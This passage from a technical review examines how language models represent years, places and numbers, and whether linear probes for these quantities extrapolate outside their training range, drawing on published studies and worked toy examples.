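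The theory also extends to maps. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components vary slowly across the country, as expected if co-occurrence depends on distance. In calculated embeddings of a square grid, the grid keeps its shape in the centre but is distorted at the edges, which suggests that a probe may be less accurate for places near the edge of a map. The proofs cover only word embeddings, and the evidence that the theory applies to language models is that their plots look similar.

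### How a probe reads a year off a set of waves

A year probe approximates a straight line by adding these waves up with suitable weights, as a Fourier series does. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for values spaced evenly on a ring, the squared error is at most roughly proportional to 1/r for one quantity, where r is the number of components the probe uses, and to 1/√r for two, such as latitude and longitude. When the ring has very many values, the unexplained variance under their formula is 39% with one sine–cosine pair, 11% with five pairs and 6% with ten. An open-ended sequence is easier to fit because its first wave rises through most of the range. If σ is half the range, that wave alone accounts for 95% of the variance of the years.

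The theorem concerns the error on the values used to fit the probe. The accompanying experiment used word embeddings for 1900–2020. In each of 100 trials, the researchers fitted an unpenalised probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the other 60. Adding components reduced the training error at about the predicted rate. The test error rose sharply when the number of components reached 60, the same as the number of training years, but a well-chosen ridge penalty removed this spike.

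A linear probe can score this well even when the representation is strongly curved. Kutluozen and colleagues show this in a simulation with known coordinates. They passed points from a square through fixed random cosine waves and then through an untrained network. With about 100 hidden units, a linear probe already recovered both coordinates almost perfectly. At 1,024 units, the activations lay on a saddle, and the coordinates explained only about a fifth of the activations' variance. When the same network was trained to output the coordinates, with a penalty on large weights, it laid the square out on a flat plane. The probe's R² was close to 1 for both the untrained and the trained network.

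A small gain from switching to nonlinear probes also does not show that the scale is straight, because on a random split a linear probe that can use enough waves predicts values along a curve about as well as a nonlinear one. Gurnee and Tegmark took such a gain as strong evidence of a linear representation. When they replaced their linear probes with small neural networks, R² in Llama-2-70b rose only from 0.911 to 0.926 for places around the world and from 0.835 to 0.839 for historical figures.

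### What happens beyond the training years

Karkada and colleagues did not fit a probe on one stretch of years and test it on another. What it would do there is a deduction from the geometry, and a toy example with a single coordinate is enough to show the effect. Let x = 0 stand for 1850 and x = 1 for 1950, and let the activation be

h = sin(πx/2)

which rises from −1 in 1750 to 1 in 1950. Fit a probe on 1800–1900, where x runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The least-squares weight is the average of x·h divided by the average of h², or 0.123/0.182 = 0.677.

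| True year | x | h | Predicted x | Predicted year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1875 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 1876 |
| 1900 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 1898 |
| 1925 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 1913 |
| 1950 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1918 |

R² is above 0.999 inside the probe range, so a random split would not reveal a problem. The noisy probe in the earlier example on shrinkage also predicted 1918 for 1950, but it predicted 1884 for 1900 and had a slope of 0.68 throughout. Here the slope is close to 1 up to 1900, averages 0.4 over the next fifty years and reaches 0 in 1950.

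The curve Karkada and colleagues derive bends sooner than this. Its first frequency satisfies tan k₁ = −σk₁, so k₁ is above π/2 for every σ, and the first wave always peaks before the end of the range and then falls. If the range is 1750–1950 and σ is a century, the peak comes in 1927. A probe that uses only this wave and is fitted on 1800–1900 predicts 1905 for 1927 but 1899 for 1950, which reverses their order.

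Adding more components makes the fit nearly perfect inside the training range but reduces the error much less outside it. In the toy example, adding a second wave, sin(3πx/2), cuts the error at 1900 from about two years to a fifth of a year, but the error at 1950 only from 32 years to 22. Least squares sets the weights so that the bends of the two waves cancel between 1800 and 1900, and nothing makes them cancel after 1900. The higher-frequency waves also have smaller amplitudes, so the probe needs larger weights to use them, and larger weights amplify any noise.

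With all the components included, the predictions outside can get worse. The weight vector of a ridge probe is always a weighted sum of the training activations, so the prediction for a new year depends only on that year's dot products with the training years. Every training year is 50 years further from 1950 than from 1900. If dot products fall off as e^(−d/σ), the dot product of 1950 with each training year is therefore e^(−50/σ) times that of 1900. This holds for every later year y, with the matching gap:

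prediction for y = 1850 + e^(−(y − 1900)/σ) × (prediction for 1900 − 1850)

The constant is 1850 because the training years are spread evenly around it, and a constant added to all the dot products cancels out. With σ set to 100 years and no penalty, the probe predicts 1900 for 1900, 1880 for 1950 and 1868 for 2000. It fits the nineteenth century exactly but does worse at 1950 than the probe with one wave. The activation for 1950 is a scaled-down copy of the activation for 1900 plus a part at right angles to all the training activations, and the probe gives that part no weight.

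The exact figures depend on similarity falling off exponentially. If it fell off more gently at small gaps, the predictions could keep rising for a while before turning back. But as long as similarity falls to a fixed value at large gaps, the predictions end up at the probe's constant. Activations in a language model also contain much more than this curve, possibly including a straight component that a probe could use.

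*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) provides the closest test of this local behaviour. It studied how language models represent bell-shaped distributions with means from 300 to 700. Probes trained to recognise one mean also worked for nearby means, but their performance decayed with distance at the same rate as the dot products between activations. The paper concludes that a single direction is valid only locally. Its probes were classifiers, so the result supports the mechanism but does not test whether a regression probe extrapolates beyond its training range.

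### Curved scales in open models

Similar curves appear for quantities unrelated to history. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) wrapped documents into lines of 150 characters and studied how seven open models represent the number of characters since the last line break. Linear probes for this count had an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.79 in Llama 3.1-8B and only 0.36 in GPT-2. When the researchers averaged the activations at each position, three principal components captured 94% to 98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2, and the positions often formed a helix in these three dimensions.

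They also used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of the features that tracked position were active only over a narrow stretch of the line. One in Llama peaked near character 62 and one in Gemma near character 69, and the peaks of the 20 features that varied most with position covered almost the whole line. Overlapping features of this kind produce a curve, because nearby positions share active features and distant ones do not.

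*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found curves for the nesting depth of brackets and for the column number in a table, in all three models it examined. The first principal component held more than 90% of the variance at middle and late layers, so these curves stay close to a line. Values can still be unevenly spaced along a line. In the sine example, one component holds all the variance, but the probe levels off because successive years get closer together.

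*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) recovered a curve for calendar time in Llama 2-7b, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data. Moving the activations along this curve changed the release years the model gave for famous songs, films and books, which is evidence that the model uses the curve.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory from distances on a line or ring to any set of moves that leaves the co-occurrence scores unchanged. For chords in 371 Bach chorales, the moves are transposition and inversion, and the embeddings match the prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other celestial objects, the moves are rotations, and the predicted coordinates are spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sine waves on a sphere. The researchers report this pattern in five of the seven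 language models they examined.

The simplest spherical harmonics are the three coordinates of a point on a globe, and the north–south coordinate is the sine of the latitude. The sine example above therefore applies, with x as latitude divided by 90°. A probe that predicts latitude from this coordinate, fitted on latitudes spread evenly between 45°S and 45°N, would place 45°N at 43°N and the North Pole at 61°N. This is also a deduction, and it applies only if the model represents the Earth as a globe.

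### Separate features for each period or country

A network could also have no scale and store only which decade or country something belongs to, with a separate feature for each. If these features are fully independent, the probe predicts its constant term, which is near the training mean, for any group left out of the fit, as it did for the missing 1840s. On a plot, the predictions drop back to the mean as soon as the true year falls outside the training data.

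The picture changes if neighbouring groups share features. Suppose each decade has its own feature of strength 1, and all decades from the 1890s onwards also share a "modern" feature of strength m. In a fit on 1800–1900, only the 1890s have both. The regression needs a large positive contribution for the 1890s, and the shortest weight vector divides it between the two features in proportion to the squares of their strengths. An event of the 1950s has the modern feature but not the one for the 1890s, so it receives the fraction

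m² / (1 + m²)

of that contribution. If the two features are equally strong, the probe dates the event to about 1871. If the modern feature is three times as strong, the date is about 1890. Events of the 1920s, 1950s and 1980s all get the same date, because none of their other features has a weight. The result is saturation near the last trained decade, even though the probe never learned any order among the later ones.

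The fraction m²/(1 + m²) is the cosine similarity between the activations for the 1890s and the 1950s. The factor e^(−d/σ) plays the same role in the exponential curve. A ridge probe depends on the activations only through their dot products, so overlapping membership features and a smooth curve give the same predictions when their dot products match. The predictions depend on how quickly similarity falls with distance. It drops to zero at once with independent features and falls gradually with a bank of overlapping hills. On a straight scale, by contrast, the dot product with 1900 keeps growing as the year moves further from the mean.

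Gurnee and Tegmark found that when they left a country out of training, the probe usually put its places in the right direction from the other countries but not in the right position. Wholly independent country features would not produce this pattern. They concede that a hierarchy of membership features that cross national borders could still explain it.

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on counts beyond its training range. They gave language models bracketed lists of words and asked for the number of items. They fitted a ridge probe to activations at the point where the answer should begin, using 320 lists of 3 to 10 items, and tested it on 200 lists of 11 to 15. At all four layers they plotted, the average prediction for every longer length was about 9.9, and no prediction rounded to the right number. When they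 left out only one count and trained on all the others, the probe got more than 70% of the lists right for each left-out count from 11 to 14.

These results rule out a wholly independent feature for each count. With such features, the probe would have read the longer lists as about 6.5, the mean of the training counts, and would also have failed on the single missing counts. Shrinkage alone doesn't explain the results either, because the predictions would have kept rising. Ait Hou and colleagues conclude that the representation has no single direction for number that one can extend indefinitely.

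The probe may level off because the representation is curved, although an exponential curve would have made the predictions fall back toward 6.5. It may also level off because different list lengths share features. At least in Qwen 2.5-32B, the study's reference model, the answers for 10 to 15 items all begin with the token "1", while those for 3 to 9 each begin with a different token. A feature that helps the model produce "1" would be active for 10 and for every longer list. A probe trained on 3 to 10 could use this feature to recognise 10, and would then predict about 10 for all the longer lists. The experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations or rule out a straight component that the fit failed to use.

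### Thin pretraining coverage at the extremes

A representation can also get worse toward the ends of a range because those values appear too rarely in the network's training text. This could matter for ancient dates, very large numbers or remote places, but it cannot explain the trouble with 1950.

Rarity can make a probe level off only if it pulls activations toward a common point, because extra noise alone would not flatten the average predictions. A network that does not recognise an event might compute an activation typical of events in general, which a probe would date near the training mean. Suppose the network recognises 90% of events 500 years from the mean and 45% of events 1,000 years from it. The average prediction is then 450 years from the mean at both distances, so the plot of averages is flat. The individual predictions would form two clusters, one near the true date and one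 near the mean. If the representation were curved instead, all the predictions would shift together.

Co-occurrence also gives less information about distance when years are rare. Two years that never appear near each other score −2 whether they are 200 or 2,000 years apart. If the sample of text is small, many pairs of rare years will score −2 for that reason alone.

Some results fit this account, but they are indirect evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark found that their probes worked much better on Llama-2 than on Pythia, an older family of open models. They suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on more text, 2 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 300 billion. Their lowest scores were for places in New York City, with an R² of 0.22 to 0.36 depending on the size of the Llama-2 model, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for places around the world. They had expected low scores there because most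 of the New York places are obscure. But those places also all lie within one city, and a narrow range of labels lowers R² by itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of obscurity.

Ait Hou and colleagues measured how often integers occur in 50,000 documents from a training mix for the OLMo models, and compared this with how often OLMo 2-32B counted list items correctly. The correlation was 0.66 over all list lengths but −0.12 for lists of eight or more items, so frequency did not explain the failures on longer lists. Wrong answers also do not necessarily mean the representation is poor. On lists of common words, OLMo gave the right number 30% of the time, while a probe on its last layer recovered it 96% of the time. That probe was fitted over the whole range of 3 to 15.

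How well the text covers a value depends only partly on how often the value itself appears. Karkada and colleagues reset all the co-occurrence scores between months to the level of chance and computed the embeddings again. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. A rarely mentioned year could likewise get its place on the curve from the people and events associated with it, although fewer of these also appear in the text for a year in remote antiquity.

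## Do probes for numbers predict values outside their training range?

In the clearest published test of number probes outside their training range, a 2019 study of word embeddings, every probe failed to extrapolate. Researchers have since found far more accurate ways to decode numbers from language models, but they have mostly tested these methods on unseen numbers inside the training range.

### The 2019 test

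Wallace and colleagues first tested NAQANet, a model that answers questions about a paragraph. It was good at picking out the largest or smallest item, with an F1 score (overlap with the correct answer, out of 100) of 67.7. When they added a random number between 1 and 20 to the figures in each paragraph, the score fell only to 64.1. When they multiplied the figures by a number between 11 and 100, it fell to 32.0. To find out whether the embeddings caused this failure, they tested probes on the embeddings alone.

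In the test described earlier, the researchers trained probes on integers from −500 to 500 and plotted predictions out to ±2,000. For all six kinds of embedding, the predictions were accurate inside the training range and wrong outside it, where they fell with word2vec and levelled off with BERT. Two of the six were networks that read a number character by character, and they failed to extrapolate even though the researchers had trained them together with the probe.

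Wallace and colleagues describe two probes for this task, a linear regression and a three-layer neural network, but do not state which one they plotted. Their main table of errors must come from the neural network. One row, which uses the base-10 logarithm of the number as the embedding, has an error of 1.20 on 0–99, and a linear regression on that single input could not get its typical error below about 13. If the plot shows the same network, it is not direct evidence about linear probes. They also write that they did not test word2vec on negative numbers because its vocabulary lacks them, yet the plot includes negative numbers.

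In a second test outside the training range, they trained a network to find the largest of five numbers. The training numbers ran from 0 to 150, and the test numbers were all above 150. The numbers within each list were close together. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Embedding | Accuracy on 151–160 | On 151–180 | On 151–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
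| word2vec | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| GloVe | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| BERT | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| ELMo | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Character network, untrained | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Character network (CNN), trained on the task | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Character network (LSTM), trained on the task | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

On unseen numbers between 0 and 99, the four pre-trained embeddings scored between 0.90 and 0.98. Outside the training range, word2vec and GloVe, which both have one fixed vector per word, did no better than random vectors. The embeddings built from characters did better, but the test was easier for them because every test number except 200 is a new combination of digits that appear in the same places in the training numbers. For example, 163 has the hundreds digit of 100 and the last two digits of 63. The network that picked the largest number was also not linear, so these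 results are only indirect evidence about linear probes.

### What the control shows about the probe

Wallace and colleagues also ran a control that used the number's own value as the embedding. The raw value worked poorly for large ranges, so they used its base-10 logarithm instead. On unseen numbers between 0 and 9,999, the probe's typical error was 275.5, with a standard deviation of 135.6 over five random splits. Its error was only 62.2 with ELMo, an embedding trained on text, even though the control's input contained the answer.

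A linear regression on the raw value would have made no error, because a weight of 1 and a constant of 0 reproduce every number, inside or outside the training range. The control's failure therefore comes from the neural network or its training. Wallace and colleagues did not include the control in their extrapolation tests, where it would have been most useful. If the network had levelled off at 500 even when given the number itself, the plateau with BERT would not have been evidence about BERT.

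Their explanation is that neural models in general struggle to predict numbers outside the training range. They cite earlier work by Trask and colleagues, who attributed the problem to the neural networks themselves. But this explanation does not apply to a linear regression, which extends a straight scale indefinitely, and it does not explain why the predictions fell with word2vec and levelled off with BERT. Like a linear regression, the three-layer network had no built-in maximum. Its hidden units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, so its predictions continue in a straight line far from the training data, and that line can rise, fall or stay flat.

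### Probes for the logarithm of a number

Later researchers probed the activations of large language models instead of word embeddings, and predicted a number's logarithm instead of the number itself. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, using 1,000 questions for each length. They fitted ridge probes (λ = 0.1) to predict log₂ of each number from the activation at its last digit. They split the questions at random into 80% for fitting, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so they did not test the probes on a held-out range of numbers.

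Correlation and R² were high at every layer. But at no layer did half of the predictions come within 1% of the true number.

A high R² is easy to obtain on these data. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, the variance of the logarithm between lengths is about 100 times the variance within a length, so a probe that only counts digits would reach an R² of about 0.99. A probe that also uses the first digit would exceed 0.999. The early layers seem to hold mainly the length. At the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions were nearly the same for all numbers of a given length, and they came close to the true values only in deeper layers, such as layer 10. Both model families use one token per digit, so a number's length is also its token count.

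A random split hardly distinguishes a true logarithmic scale from a code made of length and leading digits, but holding out a range of numbers could. Suppose we fit a probe on numbers of 2 to 6 digits and test it on 38,214,907. If the numbers lie on a straight logarithmic scale, a noise-free probe would predict 38 million. If each length has its own feature, the probe has no weight for the eight-digit feature, so it would treat the number as having the average training length of four digits and predict about 3,800. Zhu and colleagues do not report such a test.

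Their results also do not show that the models space numbers logarithmically. They chose the logarithm for numerical stability, because the largest numbers would dominate a regression on raw values from 10 to 10 billion. Over a limited range, a good fit to a logarithmic scale does not rule out a linear one.

Yuchi and colleagues fitted similar probes, with λ = 1, to seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each of their synthetic questions compared two numbers of 2 to 9 digits, one in ordinary notation and the other in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². The R² above 0.998 mentioned earlier came from a probe fitted to Mistral-7B on both notations, and its median error was about 2.3%. A probe fitted and evaluated on text from scientific papers, where numbers have many more roles, had an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19%.

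Yuchi and colleagues report their most relevant result for extrapolation in a footnote. A probe fitted only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe fitted only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. A single probe fitted on both notations worked for both, so some direction in the activations must encode a number's size in either notation, at least at that probe's layer. Fitting a probe on one notation does not reliably find that direction. They describe the single-notation probes as underdetermined.

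This test changed the notation but kept the range of sizes much the same, so it is not a range holdout. The low R² may also partly reflect a constant shift or a wrong scale, as in the earlier examples. But a probe fitted on short numbers could fail in the same way on longer ones, because it could put its weight on features that track size only among short numbers, even if the activations also contain a direction that works for all lengths.

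### Why 731 can become 231

A number's digits determine its value, so a probe can be accurate even if the network does not represent numbers on a scale of size. In the 2019 experiments, a probe on a character network with random weights had a typical error of 9.67 on unseen numbers from 0 to 999, lower than with ELMo (13.5), GloVe (13.8), word2vec (18.8) or BERT (29.0). The random network had never processed any text, so it could not have learned how large numbers are, and the probe must have computed the values from the numbers' spelling.

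The simplest digit code has a separate direction for each digit in each place, such as one for "hundreds digit 3" and another for "tens digit 3". A linear probe fitted on 0–499 can recover exact values from this code by adding each digit's contribution to the training mean. Each contribution is the digit's place value minus the training average for that place. The hundreds digits 0 to 4 therefore contribute −200, −100, 0, 100 and 200, a tens digit of 3 contributes 30 − 45 = −15, and a units digit of 1 contributes 1 − 4.5 = −3.5.

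The constant is 249.5, the mean of the training numbers. For 431, the probe predicts

249.5 + 200 − 15 − 3.5 = 431

For 731, the activation contains the direction for hundreds digit 7, which never occurred in the fit. Ridge regression gives that direction a weight of zero, so the prediction is

249.5 + 0 − 15 − 3.5 = 231

The probe still reads the last two digits correctly, but it replaces the hundreds digit with the average hundreds digit in its training data, which is 2. It therefore predicts 231 for 531, 631, 731, 831 and 931. Its predictions for the numbers 500 to 999 would run from 200 to 299 five times.

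Holding out a block of numbers would reveal this, but a random split would not, because every digit would still occur in every place in the training data. If we left out only 300–399, the probe would predict about 206 for 331, because it would in effect replace the unseen hundreds digit 3 with 1.75, the average of the remaining hundreds digits (0, 1, 2 and 4).

### Digits on a circle

Language models do seem to represent digits, but not with ten unrelated directions. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, placed the ten digits evenly around a circle, so that digit t has the coordinates

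(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

For each digit position, they fitted a linear map from the activation to these two coordinates, then converted the resulting angle back into a digit. This conversion makes the probe nonlinear in the value, although its fitted part is linear.

The probes were trained on 1,800 randomly chosen numbers up to 2,000 and tested on the other 200. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, they got every base-10 digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. Probes for base-5 digits scored 67% and 72%, and those for the other small bases tested scored at most 16%. Probes that placed the whole number on one large circle, instead of each digit on a small one, had an accuracy of about 1% or less. Because the split between training and test numbers was random, these results don't measure extrapolation.

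Coding a digit on a circle changes what an ordinary linear probe would predict outside its training range. Suppose only the hundreds digit lies on a circle, the tens and units are coded as before, and we fit a linear probe for the value on 0–499. The table shows its predictions without noise.

| True number | Straight scale | One direction per digit | Hundreds digit on a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
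| 431 | 431 | 431 | 420 |
| 531 | 531 | 231 | 420 |
| 631 | 631 | 231 | 348 |
| 731 | 731 | 231 | 231 |
| 831 | 831 | 231 | 114 |
| 931 | 931 | 231 | 42 |

With the circle, the predictions fall as the number rises, because the digits 5 to 9 lead back to 0. The word2vec predictions in 2019 also fell, but Wallace and colleagues did not check those vectors for a circle. The 231 in the last column is a coincidence. The digit 7 lies opposite 2, the average digit in the fit, and the probe happens to weight only the direction at right angles to the line between them, so both digits get the same value.

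A circular probe fitted on the same 500 numbers could predict 731 correctly. The digits 0 to 4 cover less than half of the circle, but they are enough to determine its plane, and the probe can then measure the angle of a 7 as easily as that of a 3. On activations of this kind, changing the probe's form would turn a complete failure into exact extrapolation. But if each digit has its own unrelated direction, the fit contains no information about 7, so no change to the probe's form would help.

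### Waves across the whole number

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and found waves that run across the entire range of numbers. These models have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, and each token has one input embedding, the vector that enters the first layer.

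The researchers compared four probes: a linear one, one that exponentiates a linear prediction, one based on binary digits, and one based on sine and cosine waves. The sinusoidal probe scores each of the 1,000 integers using the values of a fixed set of waves at that integer, and picks the highest-scoring one. It was the most accurate of the four and nearly perfect for most models. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings do not clearly follow the wave pattern, although the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong.

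Kadlčík and colleagues tested the probes with 20-fold cross-validation, which divides the numbers into 20 groups and predicts each group with a probe fitted on the other 19, so they did not hold out a range either. The sinusoidal probe cannot predict 1,000 or more, because its candidates stop at 999. Below 1,000, it could in principle extrapolate, because a probe fitted on 0–499 can still compute a score for 731 from the same waves. They do not report this test.

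Their results include two edge cases, 0 and 999, which lie outside the range of the remaining numbers when they are in the group left out. The probe for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model misread both, and the only other numbers it misread were 4 and 977. Two cases are too few to show an edge effect, and these tokens may be unusual for other reasons.

The follow-up paper, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended this from input embeddings to the activations inside six models. Its probe learns the frequency, height and starting point of each wave instead of fixing the waves in advance. The researchers placed numbers in real sentences about medicine, cooking and other subjects, and tested the probes on numbers left out of the fit. In all but two cases, the sinusoidal probes were right more than 80% of the time. Probes fitted on ordinary sentences also worked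 on arithmetic prompts, but did not transfer well in the other direction.

They then tested numbers from 1,000 to 10¹⁸, which these models split into several tokens of up to three digits each. Given the activation at a number's last token in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe identified the token just before it 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

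Decoding a number in pieces like this covers a huge range of values without extrapolating, as long as the training data covers the pieces that appear in each place. For 731,482, the probe identifies 731 and 482 separately, and both lie between 0 and 999. A single linear probe for the value would have to predict 731,482 directly.

In a small test on days and months in the same paper, the researchers fitted the probe on all but one item and predicted the missing one. It got 6 of 7 days and 11 of 12 months right in all six models. The error was always on the first item, Monday or January, and it stayed on the first item when the researchers reversed the list. Since the probe always got the last item right, they suspect that it has trouble with the value zero, which may also explain the earlier error on 0. December is outside the training range if the months are treated as a list, but on a circle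 it lies between November and January, so predicting it correctly is closer to interpolation.

### Splitting off the order of magnitude

Another design handles wide ranges by first predicting a number's order of magnitude. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers and decoded the number it was about to produce next. One neural network classifies the order of magnitude, such as thousands, and a second predicts the number divided by that power of ten. Both use the last token's activations from the last eight layers. The probe is nonlinear, and it predicts the model's upcoming answer rather than a number in the text.

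On artificial series with values up to 10,000 in size, it classified the order of magnitude correctly more than 90% of the time. The test series were new, but their values covered the same scales as the training data. The design also limits extrapolation in practice, because the classes stop at the smallest and largest orders of magnitude in the training data. If the largest class is 10⁴, a prediction of 10¹³ would require the second network to output 10⁹, although it was trained on values between 1 and 10 in size.

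Piskorz and colleagues also tested a version of the probe that predicts intervals, using real series with some values as high as 10¹³. The intervals were meant to contain 90% of the model's answers, but they contained 67.7% when the probe had been fitted on artificial data and 88.5% when it had been fitted on real series. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the wide range of values was the main cause. The limit on the classes makes this plausible, but the type of data changed along with the range. When a probe was fitted on real series and tested on collections left out of the fit, its intervals contained 82.1% of the answers, so some loss occurs even without the move from artificial to real data.

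Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, fitted linear probes to embeddings of whole sentences containing integers from 1 to 999. They tested 13 embedding models, using 70% of the data for fitting and 30% for testing, and did not describe holding out a range of numbers. Their scores are hard to use even within the training range, because they report adjusted R² values from 1.01 to 4.98, and R² cannot exceed 1. The adjustment multiplies the unexplained share of variance by (n − 1)/(n − p − 1), where n is the number of items and p the number of dimensions. When p is larger than n, this factor is negative, and a higher score means a worse fit. Their conclusion that numbers are easier to decode from older embedding models than from those built on large language models may therefore be reversed.

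The table lists the main test in each of these studies.

| Study | Numbers | Form of the probe | Range holdout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | −500 to 500, tested to ±2,000 | Linear or three-layer network, not stated | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 to 10 digits | Linear, for log₂ | No, random split |
| Yuchi and colleagues | 2 to 9 digits | Linear, for log₂ | No, held-out questions |
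| Levy and Geva | Up to 2,000 | Circular, one per digit | No, random split |
| Kadlčík and colleagues | 0 to 999 | Sinusoidal, linear and others | No, 20-fold cross-validation |
| *Universal Representations of Numbers* | 0 to 999, and pieces of larger numbers | Sinusoidal | No, individual numbers left out |
| Piskorz and colleagues | Artificial series to ±10,000, real series to 10¹³ | Neural networks with size classes | Only together with a change of data |
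| Deng and colleagues | 1 to 999 | Linear | No, 70/30 split |

The list-counting experiment by Ait Hou and colleagues is the closest equivalent to the 2019 test for a linear probe on a recent language model. Their probe predicted how many items a list contained, and its predictions stayed at about 9.9 for lists of 11 to 15 items. The prompt did not include the count as a numeral, so the result may not carry over to numerals such as 731.

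### Is the probe the wrong form?

Researchers disagree about what the low precision of linear probes means. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models store the size of a number on a logarithmic or nearly logarithmic scale. Kadlčík and colleagues reply that earlier probes didn't suit the structure of the embeddings, and that a probe using suitable sine waves recovers the exact number.

One of Zhu and colleagues' arguments is that small neural networks with 256 hidden units decoded the numbers no better than linear probes did. This is weak evidence on a random split, as it was in Gurnee and Tegmark's similar comparison. Zhu and colleagues' experiments on the model's answers are more informative. They added a vector along the probe's direction to Mistral-7B's activations at layers 14 to 19 while the model answered addition questions. The answer became larger in 73% of cases, in one example changing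 from 6,455 to 12,515. So the direction is related to size, but they counted any larger answer as a success and did not check whether it had changed by the right amount.

In a harder test, Levy and Geva flipped one digit's position on its circle in Llama 3 8B, which should change the digit by 5, so that 375 becomes 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A linear edit aimed at a specific number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The model's mistakes also suggest that it represents numbers digit by digit. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If it had added noisy values on a single scale, the most common errors should have been off by 1 or 2.

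When Yuchi and colleagues used a logarithmic probe's predictions to decide which of two numbers was larger, accuracy fell to chance for numbers that differed by less than about 15%, but it did not get worse for larger numbers. A logarithmic scale with constant noise would produce this pattern, but so would a code that holds a number's length and its first digit or two, so the probe's precision does not distinguish between them either. Zhu and colleagues themselves suggest that a model might use something like floating-point notation, in which a computer stores a number's leading digits and its exponent separately.

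The two views are compatible, since the same activation can encode both a number's rough size and its exact digits. Levy and Geva allow for this, and Kadlčík and colleagues cite earlier work that found both linear and periodic components in a language model's representations of numbers. Exact decoding inside the training range depends most on the periodic component, while extrapolation with a linear probe depends on the linear component and on whether the regression separates it from the periodic one.

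A small example shows how hard that separation can be. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is linear in the number and another is a cosine wave that repeats every 1,000 numbers. Between 0 and 500, the wave falls throughout, so it tracks the number almost as well as the linear coordinate does. If the two coordinates are about equally noisy, a regression fitted on 0–500 takes roughly half of its prediction from each. The predictions below ignore noise and shrinkage.

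| True number | From the straight scale | From the wave | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 86 | 93 |
| 400 | 400 | 414 | 407 |
| 500 | 500 | 453 | 476 |
| 600 | 600 | 414 | 507 |
| 731 | 731 | 274 | 503 |
| 900 | 900 | 86 | 493 |

Inside the training range, the combined prediction has an R² of about 0.996. Beyond 500, the wave falls about as fast as the straight scale rises, so the predictions stay near 500, much like the plateau that Wallace and colleagues saw with BERT.

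## Do probes for years and places predict periods and regions they never saw?

Linear probes lose little accuracy on a century left out of their training data if that data includes earlier and later centuries. They lose much more when the left-out period is the earliest or latest, and more still when a whole continent is left out. Most of this evidence comes from the places and dates that Gurnee and Tegmark collected for their study of Llama-2.

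### The Llama-2 study

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places, one each for the whole world, the 48 contiguous US states and New York City. They also built three datasets of dates, which cover the death years of historical figures over about 3,000 years, the release dates of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They fitted a separate ridge probe at every layer. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so the scores below come from a layer 60% of the way through the model. The two columns of proximity error, a measure explained below, are for the 70-billion-parameter model.

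| Dataset | Items | R² on a random split (7B / 70B) | Block left out | Proximity error, random split | Proximity error, block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 / 0.911 | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 / 0.864 | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 / 0.359 | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 / 0.835 | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
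| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 / 0.885 | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 / 0.746 | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Asking the model for a place's coordinates or a song's release date made almost no difference to the probe's scores, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered them considerably. For headlines, the probe did better when it used the activation at a full stop added after the headline.

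Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons that track time, and found one in Llama-2-7b that had a rank correlation of 0.77 with release dates. When they fixed its output at different values, the model changed the decade it gave for a famous song, film and book. This is some evidence that the model uses information about dates, but the prompts ended in "19", so the test covered only decades of the twentieth century.

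### Leaving out a country or a century

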